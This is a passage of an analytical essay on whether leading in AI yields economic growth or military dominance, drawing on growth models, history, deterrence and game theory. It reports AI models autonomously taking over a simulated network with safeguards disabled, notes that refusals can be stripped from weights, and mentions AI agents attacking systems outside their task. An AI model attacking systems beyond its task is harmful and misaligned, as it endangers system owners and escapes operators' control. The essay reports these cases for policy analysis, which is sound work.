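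Sytsma also tests whether the follower can stop a runaway leader. Under the toughest policy, full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's chips and supply chains and slows its research. In the present race this would mean China restricting the United States, the reverse of the American chip controls. If the follower starts when the leader is five times richer, strong denial prevents a hundredfold gap in only 12% of the runs with self-reinforcing AI and delays it by about a year in the rest. Starting earlier raises the success rate to about 25%. Without self-reinforcing AI, the same policy works in 93% of runs. A milder policy of keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets does much worse, with or without self-reinforcing AI.

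### How far the assumptions produce the result

The lead grows in 80% of Sytsma's simulated runs, mostly because of the range chosen for λx, which is positive when a technology gap widens by itself. Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in 62.5% of runs. The lead grows in all of those runs, because a positive λx satisfies both conditions for growth whatever the other parameters are. The share of runs with a given outcome is therefore not the probability of that outcome.

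A hundredfold gap is much more common in Sytsma's runs when λx is positive than when it is negative. About 2,500 runs should have a positive λx, and 1,942 of these, or roughly 78%, reach a hundredfold gap. About 1,500 should have a negative λx, and only 82 of these, or about 5%, reach it. The lead fades in more than half of the runs with a negative λx. Anyone who thinks self-reinforcement is likely should therefore be more worried than Sytsma's overall figures suggest, and anyone who doubts it should be much less worried.

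For λx to be positive, AI has to help with AI research and the leader has to keep enough of the benefit to itself. Chinese models' lag behind American ones has shown no obvious trend since 2024, so leakage seems to have roughly kept up with whatever advantage American developers had. The recent jump in Claude's scores is too new to show otherwise.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also poorly supported. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves by 1.4 log points a year, or doubles every six months. Automated research might make this four times faster. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up. Multiplying 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 gives about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.50. But this number is how far the leader pulls ahead each year, whereas λx is a rate per unit of existing gap. The two are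 equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. At larger gaps, a λx of 0.50 implies faster runaway growth than the estimate supports.

Denial has little effect partly because the policy Sytsma tests is small. Even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06, and λx can be as high as 0.50, so most self-reinforcing runs remain self-reinforcing. A policy that stopped the leader from automating its research would work better, but it is hard to see how a country with a fifth of the leader's income would impose one.

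Sytsma's most important assumption may be perfect substitution, meaning that AI can replace human labour in every job, so a country can always increase output by running more AI. An appendix relaxes this assumption and concludes that the basic result survives. By the appendix's own formula, that is true if AI and people are fairly good substitutes, but not if they are complements, with some tasks still needing a person. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, AI can replace people only with difficulty. A country that goes from as much AI labour as human labour to nine times as much then has 1.8 times its original effective labour, compared with five times under perfect substitution. Even unlimited AI could only double the original amount.

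A bank might use AI to draft a thousand loan agreements in a minute and still have to wait for its staff to visit the properties. As long as enough of the economy depends on work that only people can do, a lead in AI produces a limited lead in income. If AI and robots eventually do that work too, the limit disappears.

Sytsma further assumes that AI works reliably and stays under its operators' control. Accidents, misuse or loss of control could make rapid deployment a liability. The model also leaves out trade. A follower can get some of the benefit by buying the leader's AI services, unless the leader refuses to sell them.

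Another argument for runaway growth does not depend on secrecy. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, suggests that economic growth after AGI might keep accelerating, so that a country slightly ahead would always be growing faster than one slightly behind. If the follower is six months behind and both economies double every ten years, the leader is 3.5% richer. If they double every year, it is 41% richer, and if they double every month, it is 64 times richer. The arithmetic is right, but doubling a whole economy means building mines, power stations and factories as well as software, and months are a very short time for that. Davidson also leaves aside the possibility that other countries would use force before the gap became that large.

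### Ding's case for adoption over invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding tries to explain why technological revolutions have made some countries more powerful than others. He puts more weight on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which many industries can use, than on leading sectors. The usual explanation concentrates on leading sectors, where a country invents something first, dominates the new industry and profits from its monopoly. In *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), Wellisz describes Ding as arguing that long-run growth comes from spreading a general-purpose technology across many sectors, and that this decides which nations rise.

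Ding tests the idea on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Ding thinks Britain gained more from using iron machinery in many trades than from the cotton mills it was famous for. Britain had plenty of mechanics who could build, install and repair the machines. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power. American manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, and the country's colleges trained many mechanical engineers in shared methods.

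Japan in the 1980s is the best comparison with AI today. It led in semiconductors, consumer electronics and computer hardware, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but it didn't get the full benefit of its excellent chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* recounts how the United States kept its position by bringing computers into more workplaces, with a large supply of software engineers and computer scientists to make them useful.

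In Sytsma's terms, these cases suggest that ρ, the effect of better technology on wider use, is often low. Japan's lead in hardware did little to spread computers through Japanese offices. If ρ is near zero, the flywheel cannot sustain itself. The income equation also gives technology and deployment equal weight, so a follower whose technology is 20% worse can make up for it by getting enough extra work out of the AI it has.

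Three cases are a small sample, and each has other possible explanations. The United States of 1900, for example, also had a vast domestic market and abundant natural resources. None of these technologies improved itself, so the cases provide little evidence about a world with a positive λx.

A more specific objection is that AI could remove the skills shortage that Ding's theory depends on. Unlike a machine tool, a good enough AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records and teach the staff to use it. The best model might then also be the easiest to adopt, so a lead in invention would also help with adoption. Something like this already happens in programming, but a hospital that wants to use AI still has to reorganise its work, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade its doctors.

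Timing also limits Ding's argument. The adoption he describes took decades, so a government concerned with the next five years could accept his history and still want to be first, particularly if it fears cyberattacks or war more than slow growth. Companies can also deny foreign customers access to a closed model, which is harder to do with a machine that a rival can buy and take apart. But as long as open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, losing access delays the follower by months, while adoption often takes years.

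Ding thinks the United States has a better chance than China of winning the AI race. In an interview with The Wire China, he argued that political leaders concentrate on the wrong things in that race, and that America is better than China at spreading important technologies through its economy. His book concludes that the United States is also better placed to develop the skills that AI requires. A country could win by Ding's standard without having the best models, although the United States has those too.

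### Which countries use AI most

Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026 cover 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The share of working-age people who use generative AI rose from 17.8% to 18.8% worldwide. It was 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore and 13.4% in Thailand, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

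The share of working-age Americans using AI rose to 33.0%, but the country stayed in 21st place. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same figures, puts Ireland, France and Norway close to 50%. South Korea gained the most, rising from 37.1% to 40.6% in three months. Japan reached 24.7%. Richer countries averaged 28.8% and poorer ones 16.2%, and the gap widened.

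These figures test Ding's theory only loosely. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that they cover selected AI websites and apps but leave out AI features inside office programs and companies' own systems. Those are the uses most likely to change how a firm works. The figures may miss a factory that plans its production with AI, even though they count a student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay.

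Evidence from firms is more relevant, and it suggests that most AI adoption in the United States is still to come. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) find that AI use is growing quickly but most firms use it lightly or not at all. They see only small effects on productivity so far, and attribute its recent improvement mainly to causes that predate generative AI.

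China's government has made AI adoption an explicit goal. Ruby Scanlon, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), said it "was really pushing this diffusion agenda". CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) quotes her remark from an article on China's wish to protect jobs while AI spreads. A government can order state companies to use AI, but it is harder to make them use it well. It may also slow adoption if many workers lose their jobs.

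### Why AGI would not turn into power automatically

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) argues that AGI would not automatically let the United States or China dominate the other. Stokes assumes that AGI already exists or soon will, and defines it as AI that reaches human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than Sytsma's. The country with AGI would still have to find valuable tasks that the system can do more cheaply than other means, and in some areas it might never succeed.

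Suppose an AI system designs a better battery. A country gains from the design when somebody builds the factory, obtains the lithium and sells the batteries for less than competitors charge. If China has the factories and the United States has the AI, it isn't obvious which benefits more. That could depend on whether an American company can keep the design secret for longer than China needs to copy it.

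Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI acts against its operators' intentions
- political effects that follow from the other changes

Sytsma's equations cover only the growth mechanism, and Sytsma states that a decisive economic advantage does not imply an ability to coerce other countries. Some of Stokes's mechanisms can weaken the leading country. Loss of control would probably first harm the country that had deployed the most AI. The political effects could strengthen or weaken the leader, and Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society and keep social cohesion from deteriorating. A country with a growing economy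 and a failing political system might be less powerful than its income suggests.

*AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches a similar view about growth. It argues that the United States and China lead in frontier models but will not necessarily gain the most economically. Labour markets, public finances and a society's readiness for the technology will matter just as much. A country where displaced workers find new jobs quickly can adopt AI with less resistance, and its consumers can still afford what the AI helps to produce. This list of factors is harder to test than Sytsma's equations, because almost any outcome would fit at least one of them. But it covers something Sytsma leaves out by assuming that each economy already uses its people and equipment efficiently.

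### What AI has added to the American economy so far

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the American economy with and without the rise in data-centre spending since mid-2024. Furman estimated that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The total is about 0.6% if it includes the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend.

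The effect is small because the United States imports most of the equipment. Spending on data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and Furman assumes that three-quarters of the increase went on imports. When an American company buys a chip made abroad, the purchase counts as investment in the United States, but the import cancels it out in GDP. The economy was also already near full employment, and in those conditions extra demand pushes up interest rates, which discourages house building and other investment.

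Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports a figure that looks larger, an estimate by Fed economists that AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualised growth in the first quarter. An annualised rate shows how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept growing at the quarter's pace, so AI spending added about 0.2% of GDP in the quarter itself. The Fed economists also included software and power infrastructure, while Furman counted only spending above the old trend and allowed for the investment that higher interest rates discourage. Neither figure is evidence of the kind of advantage Sytsma describes, because both measure what the country spends on AI, not what AI helps it produce.

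The evidence on that second point is still thin. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the estimate. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, disputes that this was a boom. It cites a San Francisco Fed measure of productivity that removes the effects of extra equipment and of working people and machines harder. This measure grew by just 0.07%. Such measures are noisy over a single year, and electricity and computers also took a long time to show up in them, so the low figure is weak evidence about the future. It is still good evidence that leading in AI has not yet made the United States much more productive.

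In Sytsma's reinvestment loop, a country earns more from AI and then spends the proceeds on data centres, but American companies are building the data centres before those earnings arrive. Van Nieuwerburgh expects Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. They are making up the difference with leases, joint ventures and private loans. For now, the American hardware lead resembles the temporary head start ψ more than the feedback μ, because it depends on what investors expect AI to earn.

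The loop will begin to work as Sytsma describes if AI's earnings grow enough to pay for the next round of data centres, but the push will end if investors lose confidence before then. Furman's simulation suggests that losing both the data-centre boom and the AI stock gains would cut American growth by about half a percentage point in the following year, far short of a recession. The data centres would remain, but their chips would soon become obsolete.

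## Whether a lead in AI gives military superiority

In Sytsma's simulations, a self-reinforcing economic lead takes about ten years on average to become overwhelming. The military argument for racing assumes a shorter timescale, in which a country only months ahead in AI might be able to disarm its rivals before they caught up. That idea has already influenced policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The military argument is weakest for nuclear weapons and strongest for cyberattack, where a few months of progress can already be the difference between a model that always fails and one that always succeeds.

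### The steps from better AI to dominance

Some people who argue for racing are describing something weaker than the complete dominance that Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Both phrases are weaker than Bostrom's term, though *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats them as equivalent to it. The United States, for example, has had military superiority over North Korea for decades without being able to dictate to it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a strict definition of decisive strategic advantage, under which the leader gets its way in every field of power and can keep doing so indefinitely.

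The case for racing seems to need the strict version of the claim, that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a race has a finish line, which is why people don't talk of a GDP race. A decisive strategic advantage would be a finish line, and without one, coming second is much less frightening. They add that racing makes sense only if AGI is feasible soon and some other country is racing too. The second condition is uncertain, given Brookings' finding that Chinese policymakers care more about adoption and efficiency than about AGI.

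For better AI to lead to dominance, five things have to happen:

1. The country builds better AI than its rivals and stops them from stealing it.
2. The AI speeds up weapons research enough to open a large gap.
3. Industry turns the new designs into working weapons in quantity.
4. The weapons defeat the rival's forces, including its nuclear deterrent, the weapons with which it could retaliate after an attack.
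5. The government is willing to use its superiority before the rival catches up.

If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of succeeding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 17% chance. At 90% each, it would have a 59% chance. Someone can therefore think every step is likely and still doubt the conclusion.

### Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison

*Situational Awareness* makes the fullest case that a lead in AI gives military superiority. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, to work as billions of automated scientists and engineers. If they worked on weapons, they might make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

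Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a gap would mean. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

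If AI produced a century of military progress in a decade, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary research, which is at the low end of the 20-to-30-year technological lead in the Gulf War. At that speed, the present American lead of three to seven months would equal only about two and a half to six years. For it to match the Gulf War lead, research would have to run between 34 and 120 times faster than normal. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive depends on AI improving so fast that a few months separate human-level systems from far superior ones.

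A country with a 20-year lead in weapon designs would also have to build the weapons and train its forces to use them. American forces in 1991 had owned most of their weapons for years and had trained with them, yet they still spent months moving them to the Gulf and more than five weeks bombing Iraq before the ground war began. The F-35 stealth fighter had its first operational squadron almost 14 years after the United States chose its manufacturer. AI could shorten the design work and some of the testing, and small drones are much quicker to develop than fighters. Even so, *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that somebody has to source the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the finished drones to where the fighting is. China already makes most of the world's small consumer drones, so if it got hold of a new American drone design, it might produce it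 in quantity sooner than the United States could.

Aschenbrenner argues that robots will build factories that make more robots. This could eventually produce weapons in huge numbers. But existing industry has to make the first robots, and a follower a few months behind could start the same process before the leader had finished. Aschenbrenner himself expects older militaries to be outclassed "within a matter of years", so for most weapons the lead would have to last for years.

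Aschenbrenner thinks theft is the greatest danger to that lead. In 2024 he thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal their best algorithms, or the weights of a model able to do AI research. If China then took fewer precautions than the United States, it might reach superintelligence first. A rival could also wait and steal the weapon designs instead of doing the research itself.

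### Cyberattacks, which need no factory

Cyberattacks are the main exception to the manufacturing problem, because software can go from design to use in a day. The best public evidence of what current models can do is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that an AI system tries to take over. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

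In April 2026, the institute reported the first model to complete an attack on a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in, so the models had to find unplanned weaknesses. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of compute.

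The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. But a government with its own copy could remove the safeguards, so their absence from the test matters less for judging military power. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in response to the result that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

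This is better evidence for Aschenbrenner's view than anything he had in 2024. GPT-6 Astra came less than six months after GPT-5.6 Sol, and China's lag in cybersecurity is about as long. During a lag of that length, the leader may be able to break into networks that the follower cannot.

Breaking into a company's network is much easier than disabling an army. Armed forces keep their most important systems off the internet and have people monitor the rest. They can disconnect or replace a machine that behaves strangely, and an attacker who reveals a weakness usually can't use it again once the victim fixes it. Recent results from the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro on the institute's other networks suggest that the leader's advantage also disappears quickly. A government would probably find such a lead most useful for espionage, or in the first days of a war it was already fighting with other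 weapons.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Nuclear weapons are the biggest problem for the claim that a lead in AI gives military superiority, because a country losing a conventional war can still destroy its enemy's cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome even this. He argues that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage the weapons before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

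Patell and Guest doubt that a lead in AI gives military superiority. They note that an attacker needs to be confident that the damage from retaliation will be tolerable, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. They cite a forthcoming study by Coates, which concludes for this reason that sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to give a decisive strategic advantage.

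Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, roughly China's arsenal, and the attacker's strike and defences together stop 99% of them. Six would still arrive. Aschenbrenner's example of a successful defence, Israel's interception of 300 Iranian missiles, had the same reported success rate of 99%. If each warhead had the same independent chance of getting through, the attacker would need about a 99.88% chance of stopping each one to have an even chance of stopping them all. In practice the chances would not be independent, because an attack on the command system might stop every launch, while an unnoticed fault in the defences might let dozens of warheads through. The attacker could not rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy and would have to trust that it would work the first time.

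The rival could also respond while the leader was still building, by adding warheads, hiding them better or preparing to launch as soon as it detected an attack. These measures cost much less than a perfect defence, though the last makes accidental war more likely. An American government that disarmed China would still have to consider Russia, which has several thousand warheads.

Aschenbrenner can reply that all of this assumes familiar technology. Nobody can rule out an invention that makes missiles useless, and a superintelligent system would be more likely to find it than people are. Both points are true, but neither is a reason to expect the invention within a particular few months. It is easier to believe that better AI could help a country win a conventional war, for instance over Taiwan, while both sides kept their nuclear forces.

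### What a leader would do with a few months

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks people who favour racing what they would do after winning. Suppose the United States gets AGI a year before China. China would then know that AGI is possible and have every reason to copy it. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects, ask the United Nations to ban rival systems and approve air strikes, or placate China by sharing the technology. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth. Gwern suspects a government would choose something easy and temporary, after which China would have AGI too.

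Gwern compares this with the American nuclear monopoly, which is the best historical test of the argument. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, then used the weapon to destroy two cities. Its main rival, the Soviet Union, did not test one until August 1949.

The American nuclear monopoly did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union began its blockade of West Berlin. One reason was that the United States had few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and about fifty in 1948, while the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies also shortened the American lead by giving the Soviet Union the bomb's design. Weeks before the first Soviet test in August 1949, the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely year for it.

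The last obstacle was a lack of will to act. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Gwern considers this a viable plan for keeping the monopoly, but one that was never going to be carried out. The monopoly may still have had benefits, such as discouraging a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but these fell far short of dominance.

The comparison with the atomic bomb fails in several ways, some of which favour Aschenbrenner's argument. AI may help to build its successor, which a bomb could not do. American leaders in the 1940s could have used their advantage only by killing enormous numbers of civilians. If AI offered a way to disable an enemy's missiles without bloodshed, a president might be much more willing to use it. Other differences make an AI lead less useful. The bomb was already a finished weapon, and the American lead in it lasted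 four years rather than a few months. Most importantly, the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, as China and Russia now can.

Aschenbrenner's answer to Gwern's question is that the United States and its allies should use their lead to impose safety rules on everyone else, and offer the peaceful benefits of AI in return. His model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty helped stop many smaller countries from getting nuclear weapons, but it is a poor precedent for stopping the main rival, because the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all had the bomb by the time countries signed it in 1968.

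### How a rival's fear changes the calculation

A rival that believes AI can give a decisive advantage may act on that belief even if no such advantage is possible. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. When one country arms to protect itself, others feel less safe and arm in response, which leaves everyone in more danger. The dilemma is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. With AI the two are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can be used to repair them or to attack through them.

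A rival may not believe that the leading AI companies are independent of their government. When AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote.

Individual researchers can feel a similar pressure. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to do Liu's own job well within a year, but feels compelled to join "the cruel arms race" because other companies would carry on anyway. Liu also does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. This is one employee's view, not Chinese policy, but it shows that the American fear of being second exists in China too. *Please don't win the AI race* illustrates this fear by supposing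 that China is instead about six months ahead and American spies are unsure of the true gap. An American president in that situation would probably be under pressure to respond.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage an AI project rather than let one country gain control of a superintelligence. The rivals would begin with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, go on to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction and hope it will deter every country from trying for dominance, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

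For this to work, each side has to know when the other is close to a dangerous system. Satellites can detect data centres but not new algorithms. Sabotage also does less lasting damage than a nuclear strike. A developer that keeps copies of its weights elsewhere can resume work on other chips, and the attack could still start a war. Patell and Guest report wide disagreement about how likely preventive attacks are, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

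A simple inequality shows what a rival would have to consider. Let *L* be its loss if the leader comes to dominate it, *q* the chance of that happening if it does nothing, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it, and *K* the cost of attacking. Attacking pays if

*s* × *q* × *L* > *K*

The loss may be enormous, but *q* depends on several uncertain conditions. Patell and Guest stress that the rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to destroy another country's independence. If the rival puts these probabilities at 40%, 50% and 20%, *q* is their product, only 4%. Convincing the rival that the last probability is 10% would halve *q*, which might be enough to prevent an attack.

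Patell and Guest call this kind of reassurance restraint: the United States would show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it could. But an aggressive government would promise the same thing. Spending money to prove good intentions does not help much, because an aggressive government gains even more from avoiding a preventive attack and would spend just as much. A public promise puts the country's reputation at stake, but a country that dominated the world might no longer care about its reputation. Its leaders could also change, or the prospect of so much power could change their aims.

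The more promising measures reduce what the leader would gain by breaking its word. The leader could place valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it attacked. It could also build AI systems that refuse to help anyone violate another country's sovereignty. Rivals would find this hard to check, because they would need evidence that the known systems refuse and that no secret ones exist. Anyone with a model's weights can also cheaply remove its refusals. Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance would be very difficult if American dominance were certain, but more feasible if rivals had realistic doubts about it. In that case, several imperfect measures together might be enough.

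### When racing is the best reply

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models these incentives as a game. Each of two countries chooses either baseline development or accelerated development, which puts less effort into reducing risks. One country reaches AGI first and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is below 50%. Acceleration by either country exposes both to an expected harm *c* from accidents, misuse or war.

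As an example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.25. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show how the best choice depends on *c*:

| Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 1's expected payoff | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 30 | 10 |
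| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 50 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, Country 1 does better by accelerating whatever Country 2 does: it gets 70 and not 60 if Country 2 is careful, and 50 and not 30 if Country 2 accelerates. Country 2 reasons in the same way, so both accelerate and get 50, although both would have had 60 if they had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It arises when

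(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the expected benefit of accelerating alone, which is 20 here. When *c* is 30, the risk exceeds that benefit, so a country does best to be careful if its rival is careful, but still does best to accelerate if its rival does. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, because either outcome is stable and the countries need to settle on the better one.

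With *c* at 30, caution is the better choice for Country 1 only if it thinks the chance that Country 2 will accelerate is below one in three. So two governments that both want to be careful could race because neither can see what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues therefore recommend ways for countries to verify each other's AI development.

The outcome also depends on what governments believe about coming second, so exaggerating the prize can be enough to produce a race. If technology leaks quickly and *B* is 80, accelerating alone is worth only 5, and even a *c* of 10 is enough to make caution stable. A government that expects the winner to dominate it might instead put *B* at −100. Accelerating alone is then worth 50, so it would race even with *c* at 30. The RAND model requires *B* to be positive, so it leaves out the outcome that people who believe in a decisive strategic advantage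 fear most.

The model may make racing look better than it is, because it assumes that a second country that accelerates adds nothing to the danger. The cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption might be wrong. If the second racer added another 25 to the cost when *c* is 30, joining the race would give it 5 and staying careful would give it 10. The country would then do better by staying careful even while its rival raced, contrary to the common argument that a country has to race because its rival is racing.

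In a longer version of the game, the countries choose a pace and keep to it through many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does they earn returns from ordinary AI. With *c* at 10 and a 10% chance of AGI per round, caution is stable if it earns a little over 1 point more from ordinary AI than accelerating alone does. If the chance of AGI is 50%, the difference has to be 10 points. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI seems distant, although governments also feel the least need for one then.

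### Amodei's plan to slow down without losing the lead

Amodei (September 2026) tries to reconcile caution with competition in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons. Since about the summer, AI has been advancing much faster because it increasingly helps build its successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

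Under the plan, independent evaluators would first work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to allow immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies slowing down on their own should give up no more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei cites the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Amodei writes that if China led, it could use AI-driven drones and other weapons to "militarily dominate democracies".

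Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but democracies lead by only three to seven months. To get the extra time, they would need either China's agreement or a much longer lead. Aschenbrenner likewise wrote in 2024 that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains how a better model would let China dominate anyone. China could lead in factory robots while the United States led in military software, and a small advantage on a benchmark might change nothing on the battlefield. A lead would matter if it let China do something specific, such as attack American weapons in a way that American systems could neither detect nor repair. He also cites a warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that China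 might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought the United States was close to AGI. A large lead that makes Americans feel safe could therefore give China a reason to act soon.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency, for fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. This criticism is less convincing, because Amodei considers both possibilities. He says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, and that they would be dangerous "even if they avoid those risks", though he does not say how likely either outcome is.

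Others object to who would set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the dangers of commercial competition but asks whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. Amodei does ask governments to require some of these measures, which partly answers the criticism. Leavy (2026) makes a different objection in the title *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Whether the plan would help China depends on how much it would slow progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. A deliberate limit on progress could have a much larger effect.

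Amodei's first reason is the best reply to people who dismiss a lead of months. If AI is already speeding up AI research, the lead may soon start to widen by itself, and past leaks might be a poor guide to the future because the rival would have less time to copy anything. This would considerably strengthen the first two steps towards dominance, but it would strengthen the later ones less, since factories and submarines do not change as fast as software.

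*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These limits would restrain the process most likely to turn a small lead into a decisive one. The United States would reduce its own best chance of pulling far ahead if it adopted them alone, but if China adopted them too, both countries would have less to fear from being second.

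Amodei refuses to stop AI development altogether because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Anthropic takes the same position in its paper on 2028, and it is the strongest argument for racing. A democracy that gives up a lead cannot be sure that its rival will also hold back. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could use robotic police and constant surveillance to end any possibility of revolt, perhaps permanently. Even a small chance of that would justify considerable effort to prevent it, but the case for staying close to the front and protecting models from theft is clearer than the case for cutting safety work to gain a few months. An elected government or a company that controlled the same systems could also use them against the public.

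## Dependence on AI systems that users cannot inspect or leave

Customers who can easily switch to a rival AI company have some protection against bad terms. Dependence removes that protection, and tends to build up through decisions that each seem sensible. Chatbot subscribers are still only weakly dependent, but people whose employer, bank or welfare office has chosen a system for them are much more so. In June 2026 America's allies found that they were dependent too, when a US government order cut them off from two of the world's best models overnight.

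### How dependence builds up

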